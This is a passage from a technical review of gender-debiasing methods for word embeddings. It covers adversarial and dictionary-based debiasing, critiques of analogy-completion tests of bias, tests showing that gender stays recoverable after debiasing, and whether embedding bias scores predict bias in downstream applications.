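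The debiasing itself seems to have had little effect. The stereotyped pair ranked first in 48 of the 440 instances with the original vectors and 35 with the debiased ones. But Kaneko and Bollegala also trained a plain autoencoder with no debiasing losses, and that alone reduced the number to 36. In Shin and colleagues' rerun, the number was 35 with the plain autoencoder and 36 with the full method. This may be because tuning set the three gender weights to 0.0001 and the reconstruction weight to 1, so the training almost entirely optimized reconstruction.

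The method did improve GN-GloVe's vectors a little, from 97.7% to 98.4% on the whole test and from 75% to 82.5% on the held-out set. The gain was three instances, all in the held-out set.

Debiasing ordinary GloVe lowered accuracy on the Google analogies from 70.3% to 69.9%, and on MSR from 53.8% to 51.3%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell on five of six tests, by at most 2.6 points. However, biased vectors can score well on these tests because the ratings can themselves be biased. In one test, people rated "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". Kaneko and Bollegala therefore added mirrored pairs, giving "baby" and "father" the same rating as "baby" and "mother", but the results barely changed.

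### RAN-Debias: a dictionary test

Kumar and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with dictionaries. They argue that a classifier trained on biased vectors learns the bias too, and point out that the 2016 one labelled "blondes" as gendered by definition. Their procedure exempts a word from debiasing in any of three cases:

1. It is a very common function word or contains non-alphabetic characters.
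2. It is a first name or a basic gendered word such as "woman".
3. More than half of the dictionaries mention a basic gendered word in its definition.

The third rule requires WordNet and the Oxford dictionary to agree, which protects against an odd definition in either one. The procedure exempted 47,912 of 322,636 words.

They compared it with other classifiers on 352 gendered words and 352 words that should be neutral, mostly occupations:

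| Classifier | Gendered words recognized | Neutral words wrongly exempted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type used in 2016 | 59% | 2% | 79% |
| Dictionary test | 81% | 9% | 86% |
| Projection measure of Ethayarajh and colleagues | 53% | 35% | 59% |

The dictionary test finds many more gendered words, but it also exempts more of the stereotyped ones from debiasing. The last row is surprising because a rule that compares projections preserved 94.9% of appropriate analogies in Ethayarajh and colleagues' own experiment. The rule may not work as well on other words.

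For each word that isn't exempt, RAN-Debias searches for a new vector that balances three aims. Staying close to the old vector gets a weight of 6/8. Having no component along the gender direction gets 1/8, and so does moving away from neighbours that are close partly because of gender. To find those neighbours, the method measures how much of the similarity between two words disappears when the gender direction is projected out:

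β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

Here w and v have length 1, and w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of them after the projection. The method pushes a word away from any of its 100 nearest neighbours for which β exceeds 0.05. Among the neighbours of "nurse", this moved "mother" from 27th place to 144th, while "midwife" stayed second.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the method with parts switched off. Without the push away from neighbours, the SemBias scores were 93.0% definitional and 0.2% stereotyped, both better than the full method's. That version just removes the gender component, as older methods do, but applies this to a better choice of words. Hard-debiased GloVe, with its weaker list, scored 84.1% definitional. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that better word selection accounts for much of the gain.

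Debiasing did little harm to general performance. MSR accuracy fell from 51.5% to 51.0%, and similarity scores changed by less than one point. Accuracy on the Google set's syntactic questions rose from 52.3% to 62.9%, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the removal of unwanted neighbours. A low starting score is a likelier explanation, because Kaneko and Bollegala measured 62.1% for undebiased GloVe vectors from the same Wikipedia snapshot, though with a slightly different scoring rule.

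### An adversary that sees only part of the vector

Gaci and colleagues show how an adversary can coexist with valid gendered analogies. Their encoder splits each vector into one gender coordinate and a remainder, as in GN-GloVe, and the adversary sees only the remainder. The training goes like this:

1. A classifier learns to tell from the remainder whether a word is male, female or neutral.
2. The encoder changes until the classifier gives all three answers equal probability.
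3. A new classifier looks for any gender that is left, and the encoder learns to defeat all the classifiers trained so far.
4. The process repeats for 30 rounds.

Afterwards, the method sets the gender coordinate to zero for neutral words such as "nurse", keeps it for words such as "queen", and converts every word back into an ordinary vector. This avoids the conflict in the 2018 objective because gender information has to be removed from only part of each vector.

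The method of Gaci and colleagues also lacks the main convenience of the 2018 method. They train on the same lists of 223 feminine, 223 masculine and 1,031 neutral words as Kaneko and Bollegala, then use a dictionary test to decide which words lose their gender coordinate. Their 95.5% on SemBias therefore isn't evidence that the 2018 training would do well on that test, which Zhang and colleagues didn't use.

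Agreement with human similarity ratings rose on all five tests that Gaci and colleagues ran, with the largest gain on WordSim-353 (from 61.1 to 65.7). They didn't test general analogies.

### How far the SemBias results carry over

A method can do well on SemBias because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, make this objection to hard debiasing and RAN-Debias, which both act directly on the gender direction. They trained word2vec on a small corpus and compared several methods:

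| Method | Definitional | Stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.25% | 17.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 73.25% | 8% |
| Double-hard debiasing | 32.25% | 25% |
| RAN-Debias | 88.75% | 4.25% |
| Their own method | 74% | 12.5% |

RAN-Debias again performed best, so its advantage isn't limited to GloVe. Double-hard debiasing, which removes features related to word frequency before removing gender, eliminated most of the valid analogies and increased the number of stereotyped ones.

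Results on a practical task are less consistent. Kumar and colleagues tested their RAN-Debias vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. RAN-Debias cut the gap to 0.4 points. But when Gaci and colleagues repeated the test with a newer program, RAN-Debias reduced the gap only from 24.2 to 20.5 points, and their own method reduced it to 20.0. Near-perfect SemBias scores evidently don't guarantee that a program using the vectors will be fair.

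Newer research on language models often tests them on whole sentences. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) takes 1,018 biased relations from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias. It keeps only the stereotypical sentence from each pair. Researchers can use such a dataset to test whether stereotypes weaken, but not whether valid gender information survives.

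### Who decides which gender is valid?

All the methods that do well here depend on someone's classification of words, and these classifications differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated clothing as neutral, so their rule removes the gender from "bikini". Kaneko and Bollegala want to keep it. SemBias can't show which choice is right, because it tests pairs, and words like "bikini" and "beard" have no obvious counterpart of the other gender.

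Using a dictionary also requires judgement. A definition of "midwife", for example, will probably mention women because midwives look after women in childbirth. A test that searches definitions for gendered words can't easily tell a word for women from a word for people who work with women, so it might preserve the association between midwives and women, although all ten crowd workers in the 2016 study saw a stereotype in midwife : doctor.

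"Actress" is female by definition, but "actor" is less clearly male. Kaneko and Bollegala list "actor", like "she", as a word whose definition includes a gender, yet many people use it for women too. If "actor" is neutral, actor : actress is not a male-female pair like king : queen.

Validity can also depend on the pair rather than the word. "Hostess" is a female word, and host : hostess is a valid analogy, but most crowd workers still considered bartender : hostess stereotyped after hard debiasing. A method that only decides word by word whether to keep gender can't keep the first pair and reliably exclude the second.

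Ding and colleagues try to build the distinction into a causal model. They allow gender to influence a word through "resolving" variables, which are other words whose link to gender people accept as non-discriminatory. Someone still has to choose those words. Ding and colleagues use what they describe as a heuristic, picking nouns and adjectives whose vectors correlate with gender differences. On correlation alone, "nurse" could qualify as easily as "queen". This version of their method scored 90.9% on all of SemBias but only 50% on the held-out pairs. Another version, which uses Zhao and colleagues' list of gendered pairs instead, scored 95.2% and 97.5%.

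Which gender associations should be kept may also depend on the use. Zhao and colleagues object that hard debiasing removes gender information that is essential in fields such as medicine, but they also worry about programs that filter résumés. A link between a disease and women could help a medical search engine, while a link between a profession and women could make a résumé filter unfair. A single list of exempt words is unlikely to suit both uses.

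## Are analogy completions a sound test of bias?

A single completion, such as "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to ?", is weak evidence of bias, and its disappearance is weak evidence that debiasing worked. Standard code never returns an input word, so it can't answer "doctor". Many completions also depend more on which words lie near "doctor" than on the difference between "he" and "she". Both problems affect the 2018 adversarial experiment.

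### When the code may return input words

Nissim and colleagues changed the word2vec, gensim and 2016 debiasing code so that it could return any word, including the three in the question. On the Google News vectors, accuracy on the Google analogy set then fell from 74% to 21%, or from 71% to 21% if every category counts equally. The fall was uneven, as these categories from Nissim and colleagues show:

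| Category | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 89.9% | 73.8% |
| Common capitals | 83.2% | 44.5% |
| Family | 84.6% | 32.6% |
| Comparatives | 90.8% | 24.7% |
| Plurals | 86.0% | 4.7% |
| Opposites | 42.7% | 1.7% |

The famous stereotyped completions changed too. Both "he is to doctor as she is to ?" and "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" gave "doctor". "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

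Nissim and colleagues argue that "doctor" is the natural unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" English has "actress" for a female actor but no separate word for a female doctor, so an unbiased completion has to repeat the input word. If the code forbids this, they write, "the model should not be charged with bias for not returning doctor".

This is a good objection to treating "nurse" as evidence of bias, but the answer "doctor" doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased either. The unrestricted search also completes "man is to king as woman is to ?" with "king", which doesn't mean that king and queen have the same gender. In the he-she question, "nurse" came second, behind "doctor", and "homemaker" also came second in its own analogy.

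A short calculation shows why. The sum is doctor + she − he, whether the question is "he is to doctor as she is to ?" or "he is to she as doctor is to ?". If all word vectors have length 1, nurse beats doctor only if

(she − he) · (nurse − doctor) > 1 − cos(nurse, doctor)

The left side is the advantage that nurse gets from gender, and the right side is the penalty for not being the word "doctor". These invented numbers show how the penalty can hide a gender association:

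| Word | Cosine with doctor | Cosine with she minus cosine with he | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| physician | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

For the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", an unrestricted search, which can return the input words, gives "doctor". But "nurse" ranks above "physician" only because of gender, since "physician" is closer to "doctor". A test that checks only the top answer would miss this bias, so the ranking below it matters too.

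### How much comes from neighbouring words?

Before Nissim and colleagues, Linzen and Schluter had also found that analogy scores depend on the exclusion rule. Linzen tested word2vec vectors on the Google set without this rule. The nearest word to the sum was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second word in 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found a similar pattern in GloVe vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 19.4% when the code could return input words. When it returned an input word, that word was the third one 99% of the time.

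(Nissim and colleagues write that the second word usually came back. The difference may be one of phrasing, because their example is "man is to king as woman is to ?", where king is second. In "man is to woman as king is to ?", the same word is third.)

Schluter's results also show that a higher standard score doesn't guarantee a higher unrestricted one. Increasing the embedding size from 50 to 300 numbers per word raised the standard score from 46% to 72%, but lowered the unrestricted score from 30% to 19%.

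Linzen also measured how well a program could do while ignoring part of the question. These are the overall results for one set of vectors, with input words excluded:

| Method for "a is to b as c is to ?" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word nearest to b + c − a | 60% |
| Word nearest to b + c | 31% |
| Word nearest to c | 24% |

The full sum does help, but the nearest neighbour of the third word is often correct on its own. "Bananas", for example, can be the right answer simply because it is close to "banana". For plurals, the nearest neighbour was correct 70% of the time, and subtracting the step from singular to plural instead of adding it still gave the correct plural in 45% of cases.

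If the score measures only how consistent the vector offsets between words are, reversing the questions should make no difference, since it only flips the sign of each offset. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For common capitals it fell from 90% to 53%, and for American cities and states from 69% to 17%. The drop for cities is partly explained by many cities belonging to the same state, but that doesn't explain the drop for capitals.

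Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same dependence on neighbours in a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 98,000 questions about 40 relations. The method worked best when the correct answer was already close to the third word. The exclusion rule also made some factual questions impossible to answer correctly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", the correct answer is "white", which the code can't return.

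Critics disagree about why the third word so often wins. Rogers and colleagues think that the step from a to b is usually too small to move the sum away from c. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, dispute this. They find that the steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves, but that steps from different pairs aren't parallel enough. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, they split the score of a candidate d into three parts:

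(b + c − a) · d = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c

The first part is the similarity between the third word and the candidate. The second is the agreement between the two steps, which is what the test should measure. The third is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. On BATS, the first part was usually much larger than the second for the correct answers.

The second part was smaller but still positive on average for every relation. Even this could be misleading, because if all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the step from France to Beijing will resemble the step from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the steps between correctly matched pairs with the steps between shuffled pairs. Correct pairs had more consistent steps, so the embeddings encode relations between words, even though the standard test measures them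 badly. A follow-up, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), repeats this conclusion and calls the test "not a useful measure to begin with".

The shuffling test matters less for gender bias than for capitals. If words for low-status jobs lie on the female side of the space and words for high-status jobs on the male side, the embedding is biased even if no job has a particular counterpart. A completion like "nurse" for "doctor" could come from either this broad pattern or a specific link between the two professions.

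### Choosing the settings, questions and answers

Nissim and colleagues also tested the 2016 formula for generating pairs. They fixed three of the words, as in "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", and varied the formula's distance limit and the size of the vocabulary. These are some of the answers:

| Vocabulary (most frequent words) | Limit 0.8 | Limit 0.9 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
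| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | nurse | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The original settings, the 50,000 most frequent words and a limit of 1.0, give "midwife". "Gynecologist" couldn't appear because it is the 51,839th most frequent word. No test set with correct answers exists to show which settings are right.

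A strict limit on how far an answer can be from "doctor" leaves only close variants like "doctors", which can make the answer look unbiased. A loose limit allows "woman", which barely completes the analogy. So a report that "midwife" disappeared after debiasing means little unless the settings stayed the same.

People also choose which questions to ask. Researchers usually ask for the female counterpart of "doctor" and seldom for the male one. Nissim and colleagues ran both questions on the Google News vectors and allowed input words. These are the first six answers:

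| Rank | man : doctor :: woman : ? | woman : doctor :: man : ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |

The top answer is the same in both directions, but some of the other answers differ by gender. "Nurse" is third for women and "surgeon" is fourth for men, and neither appears among the first ten for the other gender. This comparison is better evidence of a gender association than the original completion.

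An analogy completion doesn't show exactly what the association is. Gynecologists, obstetricians and midwives all treat women, so when "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" returns one of these words, the answer may reflect the gender of patients rather than of doctors. Nissim and colleagues give the example of "man is to doctor as dog is to ?", which returns "veterinarian", presumably because veterinarians treat dogs.

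Choosing answers by hand makes the test even less reliable. Manzini and colleagues (2019) reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. Nissim and colleagues point out that Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the question. The program had completed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?", and the team had picked "police" from a list of top answers, so the result was the opposite of the bias they reported.

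Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in later versions, but other examples remained hard to reproduce. One was "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone". When Nissim and colleagues ran this query with the standard formula, "warzone" had an average rank of 7,172 across five sets of vectors. They couldn't tell which formula the original team had used, so the word may have ranked higher in the original results. A long enough list of candidate words will nearly always contain something offensive, and a reader who sees only the chosen word can't tell how far down the list it was.

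### What this means for the adversarial experiment

The completions that Zhang and colleagues printed for the doctor analogy don't include "doctor", so they presumably used the exclusion rule. If so, the rule may explain why both the stereotyped answer and the valid analogy remained after debiasing. This is an inference, since they didn't publish the results that would confirm it.

Even a model that made no use of gender would return "nurse", but only because the code can't return "doctor" itself and "nurse" is its nearest neighbour in these vectors.

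The same could apply to "man is to woman as he is to ?", the analogy Zhang and colleagues cite as preserved. Without the gender step, the output would lie close to "he", which the code can't return either. The nearest permitted neighbour could well be "she", because the two pronouns appear in similar contexts, and the model would then give the right answer without using gender.

"She" and "nurse" could each simply be the nearest permitted neighbour, so they aren't good evidence that valid gender information and stereotypes, respectively, survived training. They also don't show that training removed the gender step completely, and the learned vector w suggests that it didn't.

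Four outputs would help:

- **The full rankings with input words included.** These would show whether "doctor" and "he" come first, and by how much.
- **The nearest neighbours of "doctor" and "he".** Readers could compare these with the debiased completions.
- **The reversed questions.** If "woman is to man as he is to ?" also gives "she", the answer can't come from the direction of the step.
- **Valid analogies whose answer isn't the nearest neighbour of the third word.** The model can't answer these correctly by returning the nearest permitted word.

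The third check is especially useful because "she" would be a wrong answer to the reversed question. Moving from "woman" to "man" should, if anything, push the result away from "she".

The exclusion rule probably doesn't explain everything in the doctor table. Before debiasing, "nurse" had a score of 1.0121. If the scores are dot products between vectors of length 1, and if one ignores the small adjustment that the model makes along w, the score of "doctor" would have been

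1 + doctor · (she − he)

"Doctor" would therefore have ranked above "nurse" only if it was closer to "she" than to "he" by more than about 0.012. If it was closer to "he", as one might expect, "nurse" would have ranked first even without the exclusion rule. In that case, the original stereotype may have been real, but its survival after debiasing could still be an effect of the rule.

The neighbour explanation also only partly fits the "director" example from Choenni and colleagues. "Director" is missing from both lists, and "co-director", the top answer after debiasing, is an obvious neighbour, but the women's names that remain after debiasing probably aren't.

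### What analogies are still good for

One real advantage of analogies is that people without technical training can understand them. Most readers can't interpret a cosine of 0.2 between "nurse" and a gender direction, but they immediately understand "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker." Crowd workers can also judge whether such a pair reflects a stereotype.

The 2016 generator also avoids some of these problems. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave it only "she" and "he", so nobody had to decide in advance to ask about doctors. Nissim and colleagues agree that this leaves less room for subjective choices. The neighbour problem is also smaller, because once a pair is within the distance limit, its score depends only on the direction between the two words, not on how close they are.

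But the generator can't produce "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because the difference between a word and itself has no direction. It also returns the 150 highest-scoring pairs out of hundreds of millions, and would do so even for an embedding with very little bias. The 29 pairs that most workers called stereotyped therefore show that strong stereotypes exist in the vectors, but not how common they are among ordinary words.

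None of these critics claims that embeddings are free of bias. Nissim and colleagues write that embeddings encode human biases and that the problem deserves attention. They worry that badly chosen analogies can exaggerate some biases and hide others.

### What a fair report would contain

A fair report on a debiasing method would start with the unrestricted rankings, preferably the first ten answers with their scores, and could give the standard results alongside them. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which applies the same arithmetic to sentence vectors, gives both by scoring each formula with and without the exclusion rule. The report should also list the nearest neighbours of the third word, as Linzen recommends, so that readers can see how adding the difference between the first two words' vectors changes the answers.

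The report would also use many questions, chosen before anyone sees the answers, and run each one in both directions. This has a mathematical advantage. With dot products as scores, the difference between the scores of "nurse" in the two directions is

nurse · (doctor + she − he) − nurse · (doctor + he − she) = 2 nurse · (she − he)

"Doctor" cancels out, and with it the closeness of "nurse" to "doctor", leaving only how much closer "nurse" is to "she" than to "he". The cancellation also works for the 2018 model because its transformation is linear. The transformed version of she − he replaces she − he on the right.

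Finally, the report would score three kinds of questions separately:

- **Valid gendered analogies**, such as brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter, have known answers, so accuracy is a suitable measure. Questions that the original vectors answer correctly without the exclusion rule are the most informative. This example is one of them on the Google News vectors.
- **Stereotyped analogies** have no agreed answer. The useful measure is how much the ranking changes when "he" and "she" trade places, across a whole list of occupations.
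- **Gender-free analogies**, such as capitals and verb forms, show whether debiasing damaged the rest of the embedding. Their accuracy should stay about the same.

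## Can gender still be recovered after debiasing?

Much of the gender information can still be recovered. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she", but its neighbours are still words like "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a simple program can use them to work out that "nurse" was originally closer to "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this with a series of tests in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They consider it a more serious problem than stereotyped analogies, which they call "party tricks". They worry mainly about systems like a résumé filter that learns from biased past decisions to prefer typically male words, without ever using "he" or "she".

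### Tests on hard-debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg took the hard-debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published. They removed gendered words such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 common words and phrases. For each one, they calculated the original bias, meaning its projection on he − she before debiasing. They then tried to recover this bias from the debiased vectors in several ways:

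- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and had a standard algorithm, k-means, sort them into two groups by distance alone. Random groups would match the old genders about 50% of the time.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours used to lean male, and correlated this share with the word's own original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.
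- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it guess the old gender of the other 4,000.

They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, the method that trains new vectors with a separate coordinate for gender, and compared it with ordinary GloVe:

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
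| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on the clustering test but worse on all the others. Gonen and Goldberg don't say whether they removed GN-GloVe's gender coordinate before testing. Neutral words still differ on that coordinate, so it may account for some of the 96.5% accuracy with which a classifier predicted their gender bias.

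The hard-debiased vectors were also tested with WEAT, which measures associations between groups of words, using first names such as Amy and John. Female names were still closer to family words and male names to career words. Gender was also still linked to arts versus mathematics and to arts versus science, though the link for arts versus science was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

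These results are convincing, but the clustering and classification figures come from the most biased words, which are the easiest to sort. Some of those words should also cluster because their meanings are related. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding will place "breastfeeding" near other words about motherhood, so 50% accuracy is the wrong target for this list. The professions are a fairer test because they are the words that debiasing was supposed to fix. Their correlation fell from 0.747 to 0.606, a real improvement, but most of it remained.

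### Why removing one direction changes so little

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. For two vectors w and v of length 1, projecting out the gender direction g changes their dot product to

w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

The subtracted part is a product of two projections, so it is small unless both words are strongly gendered. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a projection of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.50. Removing g and rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives

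(0.50 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.47

Now suppose "captain" has a projection of −0.25 and a cosine of 0.10 with "nurse". The same calculation raises that cosine to 0.17. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain", so a clustering program will still group the first two together. (The numbers are invented, but quite large projections are needed to change the outcome.)

The gender direction is therefore a good measure of a word's gender association, but it doesn't hold all of that association. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) summarizes an argument from 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. This is compatible with the finding that one direction dominates the differences between pairs like "he" and "she", because those pairs differ in little besides gender. "Nurse" and "captain" also differ in everything that distinguishes hospitals from ships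 and sports teams. In text where women and men appear in different settings, all of those differences are clues to gender.

### What this means for the 2018 method

Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, since it relies on the same gender direction. But they added in a footnote that they "did not verify that".

The original method doesn't change the stored word vectors during training, so a résumé filter that loads them gets all the gender information they originally contained.

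Even applying the learned transformation to every word would lose no information. Because the reported w has a length of 0.96 rather than 1, the formula ŷ = v − w(wᵀv) leaves about 8% of the component along w. Anyone who knows w can reverse this exactly:

v = ŷ + w(wᵀŷ) / (1 − ‖w‖²)

This amounts to multiplying the shrunken component by about 13. A linear classifier doesn't need to be given w, because it can learn larger weights along that direction during training. In principle, it could predict gender exactly as well from the transformed vectors as from the originals.

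The same is true of the adversary, which is also linear. With enough training against this fixed w, it could predict the protected variable as well as it could without debiasing. Any advantage the predictor had at the end of training therefore came from the adversary not being fully trained. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula and the length they report.

Clustering and neighbour tests, by contrast, use distances as they are and don't relearn any weights, so for them shrinking a component to 8% is nearly the same as removing it. But it is only one component, and w is 55 degrees away from the gender direction, so the old groups should survive about as well as they do after hard debiasing, or better.

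### Kenna's test of an adversarial variant

Kenna did run the clustering and neighbour tests, but on the variant that retrains the word vectors. Kenna first trained word2vec for 750 passes over Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, then for another 750 with the adversary. For comparison, Kenna applied projection to the vectors from the first stage. Both methods used *he* and *she* as the only word pair.

| Vectors | Clustering accuracy | Neighbour correlation |
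|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| After projection | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| After adversarial training | 66% | 0.431 |

The results for projection are close to those on Google News, which suggests that the tests also work on a small scale. Adversarial training did much better, and Kenna reports that it also beat projection with other training settings. So Gonen and Goldberg's guess seems to have been wrong for this variant. That is plausible, because retraining can move each word separately, while the 2018 method applies the same transformation to every word.

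I would still not rely on this result much, for several reasons. (The same reservations would apply to any experiment of this size.)

The corpus is so small that the 400 words in the clustering test make up almost a third of its 1,312-word vocabulary, compared with 4% in the Google News test. It is also a novella about one family, where "he" and "she" mostly refer to a few characters, so the gender direction may partly reflect differences between Gregor Samsa and his sister as individuals.

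The comparison isn't quite fair either. The adversarial vectors had twice as much training as the others, and Kenna didn't train a version for the same extra time without an adversary, so some of the change could come from the additional training alone.

Kenna didn't test whether the debiased vectors were still useful, which is the biggest gap. Replacing every vector with random numbers would bring clustering down to about 50% and the correlation to about zero, beating all the methods in the table. Kaneko and Bollegala guarded against this by checking analogies and word similarity after debiasing. Kenna's vocabulary was too small for most of the usual test questions, so a proper check needs a larger corpus. Kenna presents the result as a reason for further work, which seems right.

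### New classifiers against trained adversaries

Kenna also left out the classification test, which trains a program to detect gender. This matters because adversarial training can leave gender information that a new classifier can detect, even when the original adversary no longer can.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with networks trained on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and another was whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary was trained to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the network's internal vector. The race labels came from a model that used location and dialect. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

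During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which looked like complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its internal vectors:

| Attribute and task | New classifier, network trained without adversary | New classifier, network trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Race, emoji task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |
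| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced a new classifier's accuracy at predicting gender by less than two percentage points. The new classifier had no more capacity than the adversary, so size can't explain its success. A likely reason is that the adversary trained against a network that changed at every step, while the new classifier trained on a fixed one.

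Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to up to 8,000, gave its loss more weight, and used up to five adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of gender to 54.1%, the best result for that attribute. But no setting worked best in every case, and some made recovery easier. With 5,000 hidden units, the recovery of age rose from 57.3% to 60.2%.

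More recent methods have the same weakness. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six adversarially trained methods for hiding personal attributes in motion-sensor data. On a score that rises with a classifier's accuracy, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18% for gender, while newly trained ones scored between 56% and 66%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a simple classifier recovered much of what adversarial training had apparently suppressed.

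*TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, points out that if an attack's accuracy is above chance, some information remains, but accuracy at chance doesn't show that the information is gone. A better attacker might still find it. By this standard, Kenna's 66%, compared with 50% for chance, shows that some gender information survived debiasing.

### Effects on programs that use the vectors

Whether leftover gender information causes harm depends on how a program uses it. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their debiased vectors "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias". Three years later, a study co-authored by Bolukbasi found that the vectors did amplify gender bias in one application.

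In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained networks to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. For each of 28 occupations, they compared how often the network correctly predicted the job for women and for men who held it, then averaged the gaps. They also trained a classifier to predict gender from the network's internal vector.

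| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average gap between women and men | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| GloVe, with gendered words removed from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard-debiased vectors | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Vectors with every word debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap. Prost and colleagues argue that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that in ordinary vectors their small, haphazard gender components obscure the clear signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing sets those components to zero but leaves "she" unchanged, so the network can detect the person's gender more easily.

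The last row avoids this by debiasing gendered words too. But that gives "he" and "she" the same vector, so she − he is zero and gender can no longer affect any analogy. This conflicts directly with the aim of keeping valid gendered analogies. The exemptions that preserve "queen" also help a classifier identify women.

Merging the pairs was also essential. When Prost and colleagues projected the gender direction out of every word but didn't merge the pairs, the gap was 10.3 points, slightly worse than the 9.1 with ordinary GloVe. This version is the most similar to applying the 2018 transformation to a whole vocabulary, so doing that probably wouldn't have helped either. The 1.2-point difference is small, though, and they give no error margins.

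### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether lowering an embedding's WEAT score makes the programs that use it fairer. They made less biased and more biased versions of word2vec and fastText vectors, then used them to train programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and the programs' fairness. The clearest correlation, in the pronoun task with word2vec, was moderate.

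The team left out methods that project out a gender direction. Because those methods don't change which words cluster together, the team expected them to improve WEAT scores without making applications fairer.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found that this comparison was flawed because the WEAT word lists covered topics like mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test was about jobs. With the original lists, they also found almost no correlation (between −0.22 and 0.11), but it rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 when they measured WEAT on the job words from the pronoun test. Matching the words helped little for hate speech, where the correlations for gender stayed between −0.14 and 0.33.

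An embedding score can predict bias in an application if the score and the application's bias test measure the same thing and the application depends directly on links between words. Even then, the score can't replace testing the application. In Katô and Miyao's results, vectors with a WEAT score of zero still left a gap of about 10 points on the pronoun test.

### Evidence from newer models

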